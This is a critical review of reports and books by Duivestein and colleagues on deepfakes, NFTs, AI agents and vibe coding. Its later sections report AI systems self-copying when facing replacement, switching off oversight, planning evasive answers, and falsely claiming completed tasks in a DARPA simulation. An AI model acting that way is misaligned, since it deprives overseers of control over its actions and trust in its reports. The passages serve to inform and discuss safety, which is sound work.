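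The best defence of *Real Fake* comes from its own chapter on reasoning. Outside a laboratory, people rarely judge a clip by its pixels. They ask who sent it, whether it makes sense and what others think. An employee of the Dutch bank Bunq received a deepfake video of the chief executive asking for a money transfer, and didn't fall for it. Such vigilance can also fail. Bot Uitgevers' *Bronnen*, the source notes to the 2024 edition, list a Hong Kong case in which a finance worker paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The worker had been suspicious of the first message, but seeing the familiar faces of several colleagues on the call removed the doubt.

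Teaching everyone to be more suspicious also leads them to doubt real videos. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 videos are deepfakes, and viewers perform as they did in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. They would catch about 7 of the 10 fakes but also reject about 208 of the 990 real videos, so nearly all the videos they called fake would be real. Such mistrust would help a politician who wants people to doubt a real recording.

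### The golden future and shared truth

Keen's introduction contains the strongest objection to the book's optimism. He takes it from the American writer Jonathan Rauch, who argues in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021) that democracy and individual liberty depend on a shared respect for truth. People can disagree about almost everything, but they need an accepted way to find out who is right. If every story is equally believable, courts, elections and newspapers lose their authority.

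Keen doesn't entirely side with Rauch. More than half of Republican voters told pollsters that the 2020 election had been stolen, and Keen wonders whether they really believed it or were "playing games with reality". The second explanation doesn't fit *Real Fake* itself, which describes the crowd at the Capitol in January 2021 as so convinced of the theft that it invaded the building. Some of those people went to prison. They weren't playing a game in Huizinga's sense, where the players know they are playing and can stop.

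Experiments on the liar's dividend give Rauch some support, though less than one might expect. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five of them with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a real political scandal and then read a made-up response from the politician. Calling the story false won back more support than apologising or keeping quiet. This tactic worked when the evidence was a written report but mostly failed when it was a video. It helped individual liars but didn't lower people's general trust in the media. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may well offer less protection against the tactic now.

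Van Doorn's 2023 article is more pessimistic than this evidence suggests. It stretches the term "liar's dividend" to cover the general confusion caused by repeating lies often enough, and concludes that the loss of one shared truth is an existential threat to democracy. This is essentially Rauch's position, although the people taking it here also promise a golden future.

*Real Fake* reconciles the two by arguing that societies correct themselves. Sensational newspapers freely invented stories in the late nineteenth century, until readers tired of it and papers that separated fact from fiction did well. Subscriptions to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* rose sharply during Trump's first presidency. In 2023 van Doorn added some practical measures: digital signatures that prove where a picture came from, media lessons like those in Finland, and laws that require openness about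 what is fake.

This view has some support. *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments involving 20,685 people and found that deepfakes provoked emotions, while their effect on credibility and sharing depended on media literacy. AI may also help. The notes to the 2024 edition cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about a fifth, for at least two months. That is close to the restoration Duivestein and his co-authors hope for, and it fits their view that people respond to arguments. But a chatbot that can argue someone out of a false belief can presumably argue someone else into one, so its effect depends heavily on who runs it.

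Deepfakes threaten the people they depict as well as shared truth. According to *Deepfakes*, by the Dutch legal scholars van der Sloot, Wagensveld and Koops, more than 95% of deepfakes were pornographic, often made without the consent of the person shown. That share may have fallen now that people use generative AI for so many other things, but the harm continues. A victim is hurt even when every viewer knows the video is fake, so better detection wouldn't help her much. *Real Fake* mentions and condemns such videos, but "playing with reality" is a poor description of what happens to victims who never consented.

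### NFTs and the metaverse

Real Fake described crypto media, above all non-fungible tokens (NFTs), as the beginning of a fifth media revolution. NFTs are blockchain entries that record who owns a digital item, and the book suggested that communities built around such items might become a "decentralized version of Disney". VINT's newsletter was just as enthusiastic, and SogetiLabs recommended a video about NFTs and the metaverse, describing them as "a market exploding in popularity".

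The market collapsed in 2022. The book's sources include the auction of the first tweet, which sold for $2.9 million in March 2021. When the buyer tried to resell it a year later, the highest early offer was about $280. In 2024 the authors wrote that crypto art had slowly disappeared from view and that they had replaced it in their presentations with newer trends. It's good that they acknowledged this, but changing the presentations doesn't explain why the revolution didn't come.

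Van Doorn wrote in November 2021 that the metaverse was coming "slowly, slowly, slowly, but surely". He cited the "long nose of innovation", the idea that inventions spend many years in obscurity before they take off. Successful inventions often follow this pattern, but plenty of others stay obscure. Because he gave no date, his forecast can't be proven wrong.

The metaverse that Mark Zuckerberg promised has done badly so far. Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, and Microsoft closed its social virtual-reality platform AltspaceVR in 2023. Online game worlds have done far better. Roblox grew from under 50 million daily users in 2021 to more than 100 million in 2025, mostly on ordinary phones and computers. The authors had included Fortnite and similar games in their account of the metaverse, so some of that growth supports their view.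 But people were already playing those games when the book came out, and few have moved their work or social lives into a virtual world. By 2024 the authors were asking whether everyone would soon live in the metaverse "or not".

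## Reports and talks on artificial intelligence

Duivestein's work on AI began well before *Real Fake*. In 2016, VINT opened a series of four reports with an executive introduction, which SogetiLabs lists among his publications. The summary in SogetiLabs' *Machine Intelligence* (2016) presents AI as "The Next Big Thing" after mobile, big data and the internet of things, and one that would speed up all three. SogetiLabs launched the report sixty years after the Dartmouth College project that gave artificial intelligence its name, and claimed that the tools were finally ready, which was a good call six years before ChatGPT.

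### The Frankenstein Factor

Duivestein wrote the last two reports in the series with Van Doorn and Pepping. *De FrankensteinFactor* came out in May 2017, and the Dutch edition of *AI First* followed that November.

The first of these, Sogeti's *The Frankenstein Factor in IT*, is about fear of AI. Pepping (2017), in *New Report*, called it an anatomy of that fear, with four "FrankensteinFactors" to explain where it comes from. The report draws on Sigmund Freud and Ernst Jentsch, who wrote about the uncanny feeling that lifelike machines can cause, and on the existential psychiatrist Irvin Yalom. Its practical advice is to ask "What would Elon do?", because Elon Musk talks openly about his fears of AI while investing in it as fast as he can.

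Knowing where a fear comes from doesn't settle whether it is justified, though. In *Superstupidity and Artificial Intelligence*, Van Doorn wrote that the report casts the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as the "Chief of Fear", and that he himself, as a science fiction fan, enjoyed such "free format philosophy". Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal in ways that are disastrous for them. That argument has nothing to do with uncanny robots, and psychiatry can't show whether it is right.

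Duivestein gives a talk with the same title. According to Speakers Academy, it starts from the idea that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either, and that the outcome depends on what people do with it. The first half of this idea is a well-known saying of the historian Melvin Kranzberg, but he meant that technologies often have large effects that nobody using them intended, which fits poorly with the second half.

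The talk also points out that people have always feared new technology. But some of those fears were correct. Duivestein and his co-authors later gave a good example, the lawyer Ralph Nader's 1965 warning that American car makers were selling dangerous cars.

### The autopilot question

Office workers were already asking AI questions when *The Intelligent Interface* appeared. In its summary, SogetiLabs describes workplaces divided between people who reject AI and people who embrace it but hold back until there are rules for using it safely. It also claims that prior knowledge now matters less at work, since AI "tirelessly provides relevant answers".

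SogetiLabs' *Autopilot Yes/No* (2025) is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. Duivestein wrote it with Van Doorn, Pepping and two Sogeti executives, Joakim Wahlqvist and Mike Buob. They ask whether people should let AI agents work on their own or stay in control themselves.

They break the question into three parts. Autonomy is an agent's ability to choose, agency is its ability to act, and authority is the scope within which it may act. A thermostat has all three, but it follows a fixed rule in a tiny domain. An agent built on a language model makes a best guess, so its behaviour is harder to predict, and the limits of its scope are often unclear.

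Even an AI that can only give advice can cause trouble. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but Moffatt won the case.

The authors then turn to self-driving cars, for which engineers distinguish six levels of automation, from none to a car that needs no steering wheel. They conclude that autonomy is a matter of degree. This is a better answer than the title suggests, because a company can let an agent look up flights freely, require approval before it books one, and deny it access to the payroll. The authors recommend clear boundaries and monitoring, but they don't offer a way to decide how much freedom to give an agent for a particular task.

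One reason the report discusses Big Tech's power is that the companies selling AI agents profit from exaggerating what agents can do. It quotes Marc Benioff of Salesforce on a "trillion-dollar industry", alongside critics such as Luciano Floridi, who calls the promises ludicrous. Including this criticism is fairly brave, since the company behind the report also sells AI services.

The other reason is control. Medieval churches drew pilgrims with mechanical statues, and princes used moving figures to impress their guests. The authors argue that AI agents likewise serve whoever owns them and that an agent that makes choices for people can also shape what they want.

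One example is their own experience with Boardy, an AI that introduces people to each other on LinkedIn. It phoned them, found them a contact and sent the introduction. A week later they learned that it had also sent its users messages in the style of Donald Trump, including remarks on women's appearance. They treat this as an agent going wrong, but Boardy's chief executive admitted that the campaign was his idea. The agent had done what its owner wanted, which is a reason to look at who owns it.

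The three authors, who had written a book about telling real from fake, are less careful with some of their evidence. They write that Mark Zuckerberg "admitted" that the FBI and CIA can read users' messages despite encryption. Their footnote cites an entry from EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that collects and debunks false stories, and the entry's title labels the claim as disinformation.

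Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to keep control of AI. At the SXSW festival in 2025, the futurist Amy Webb described an experiment by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which three AI agents had to find and dismantle bombs in a simulation. The agents picked a leader among themselves. Then they registered the bombs they had already dismantled instead of looking for new ones.

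The report's advice to monitor agents and set boundaries is sound, but boundaries alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents needed no extra authority to get credit without doing the work. Somebody has to check that the bombs are really gone instead of relying only on the agents' reports of success.

### Catastrophic risk and regulation

Duivestein's 2017 work treated fear of AI as mainly psychological. By 2025 he and his co-authors were taking the evidence for that fear more seriously. *Autopilot Yes/No* describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models in simulated companies encountered information that they were about to be replaced. They tried to copy themselves to another server in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model. Some switched off oversight, and one planned to give vague answers when researchers asked what it had done.

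The authors report that Apollo's director stressed that the scenarios were not meant to be realistic, and add that the threat may not be realistic yet but could become so in the near future. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who warns that people cannot control what they do not understand.

Neither this report nor the one that followed it estimates the chance of a catastrophe, takes a position on whether AI could wipe out humanity, or calls for a pause in development. Most of the harms they discuss are smaller, such as bad advice, manipulation, dependence and lost skills. This may be because their readers are mostly managers deciding what to buy.

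The report is also inconsistent about what AI is. One chapter flatly denies that machines can reason or be intelligent, but says a few pages later that modern automata can reason "just like humans". This matters less for safety than it might seem, because an agent that disables its monitoring is just as dangerous if its reasoning is only an imitation.

They are much clearer about regulation, which they favour. Their main argument draws on Nader's book about car safety. In 1965, 47,089 people died on American roads, or 5.3 for every 100 million miles travelled. General Motors had left a $4 stabiliser bar off one of its models because it thought the part too expensive. Nader's book helped to bring about a federal safety agency and mandatory standards, and by 2023 the death rate had fallen to 1.27. They want "robust legislation" for AI agents too, and mention British rules that make manufacturers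 liable for accidents caused by self-driving systems.

The analogy works well for ordinary accidents but less well for a catastrophe. Regulators improved cars by studying decades of crashes, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

The report's firmest statement is "More regulation, not less", in a chapter on Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*. The report clearly supports this view but attributes the specific proposals to Harari, including stricter laws on AI-generated content and technical limits on AI that produces stories without human oversight. It doesn't assess the main existing law, the European Union's AI Act, and calls it "proposed", although it had entered into force in August 2024.

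### Vibe coding

Vibe coding means describing in ordinary language what software should do and letting AI write the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in early 2025. Duivestein, Van Doorn, Pepping and Buob wrote SogetiLabs' report on the practice, *Vibe coding* (2026), the second in the Autopilot series.

The paper describes three possible futures for vibe coding. In "institutionalisation", it becomes normal, but professional developers stay in charge and test the results in secure environments. In "niche practice", it proves too unreliable for large systems but remains in use for prototypes and at hackathons. In "cognitive flattening", a generation learns to ask for software without learning how it works. All three scenarios are about the future of vibe coding, although the paper introduces them as scenarios for the future of work.

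The chapter on work is gloomier. Juniors used to learn by writing simple code, and the authors ask where the next seniors will come from if AI writes that code and seniors review it. They also give the opposing view of Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who argues that juniors are cheap and often the best at using AI, so companies that stop hiring them will run out of experts. The authors leave the dispute open.

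They don't estimate how likely the scenarios are, and two of them could easily both happen. A company could test its generated code thoroughly while its new employees never learn to write code themselves. The chapter on work describes roughly this situation, which fits poorly with the optimistic claim in *The Intelligent Interface* that prior knowledge matters less.

The report's boldest claim is that a single prompt can sometimes produce what "once required several people to plan or execute". The report's own evidence is mixed. An unnamed manufacturer took five weeks to rebuild an app that had stalled after eight months. But in an experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR tested the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

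Their most literal example is a demonstration on Dutch television in April 2025. Alexander Klöpping had built a virtual marketing agency to promote a new book by the author Carry Slee, with AI playing the creative director, copywriter, media strategist and project manager. The AI produced a complete campaign without human colleagues, but Klöpping first had to set up each role in an automation tool. Their account of the demonstration doesn't mention whether the campaign sold any books.

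The claim is plausible for some jobs, but "a single prompt" poorly describes how the larger ones get done. The manufacturer's five weeks included confusion and manual repairs, and an education company took six weeks to move 70% of its old platform to newer technology. In both cases, developers worked alongside the AI agents. The niche scenario looks unlikely, since AI was already writing around 30% of the production code at several large technology companies, according to the report's own figures.

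Involving developers also matters for safety. According to the report, 170 of 1,645 apps made with the vibe-coding service Lovable were leaking users' data. An experienced engineer might have caught many of those leaks, but the service appeals to people who don't have an engineer.

The report is an experiment in what its authors call "vibe writing". They produced the text in conversation with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral, sometimes by voice in the car, and list "AI" as an author. In the 2024 edition of *Real Fake*, they had stressed that humans wrote the whole book. In this report, they admit that they kept some of the AI's sentences because they could not have written them better themselves.

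They also write that they needed a "bullshit detector" to weed out the worst of it, but some errors remain in the report. The footnote for a claim about AI-written code at young companies cites an article listing layoffs. They write that critics accused Trump in 2024 of letting chatbots set his tariffs, but the blog post they cite is from April 2025. They also date Karpathy's joke that English is the hottest new programming language to early 2025, two years after he made it. People make such mistakes too, so the models may not be to blame. But with AI as another author, it is even harder to tell which opinions began with Duivestein.

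### Companies without AI

SogetiLabs also lists *A Discovery Journey into Regenerative Intelligence* among Duivestein's reports, and recommends it to readers who want "longer-term footing". The report starts from the year 2125. Today's readers won't be able to check it, so it is best read as an exercise in imagination.

According to his profile at the agency The Next Speaker, every company will fall into one of two groups by 2030, "those using AI and those going out of business". The wording may be the agency's rather than Duivestein's, and it may not be original. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has made the same prediction in nearly the same words, and the preceding sentences in the profile closely follow Bill Gates's 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*. Gates came to the milder conclusion that businesses would stand out by how well they used AI.

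Still, the forecast fits "adapt or die", and a softer version appeared under Duivestein's name in 2017. *AI First* opens with surveys in which companies that actively used AI made better profits than their competitors, and AI was expected to raise profits by almost 40% in less than twenty years. It adds the caveat "if we can believe the surveys", which is sensible because profitable companies can afford to experiment, so higher profits may lead to AI use as well as result from it. In PR Newswire's *New report on machine intelligence*, Van Doorn dropped the caveat and told companies that their competitors would "certainly" use AI to get ahead.

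The forecast is still far from coming true, though its deadline hasn't passed. *Autopilot Yes/No* cites a late 2024 figure from The Economist that only 5% of American organisations used AI in their products and services. The share has probably risen a lot since. Even so, for the forecast to come true, every company still without AI would have to start using it or be on its way out of business within about four years. Many of them are small local firms whose customers have little interest in how they do their paperwork.

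*Vibe coding* cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab report in which 95% of organisations got no measurable return on their investments in generative AI. ITPro's *IT leaders don’t trust AI agents yet* describes a survey by Capgemini, Sogeti's owner, in which only 2% of organisations had fully scaled up AI agents. Capgemini, which sells this kind of project, nevertheless projected average gains of about $382 million over three years for organisations that did so, against $76 million for the others.

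AI is improving quickly, and a technology can spread widely before it affects profits, so adoption could look very different by 2030. By then almost every company may use AI in some form, if only because it comes built into the email and accounting software they buy. That would be weak evidence that companies need AI to survive. Some companies without AI will close by then, as companies of every kind do each year, so a fair test would compare their closure rate with that of similar firms that use it.
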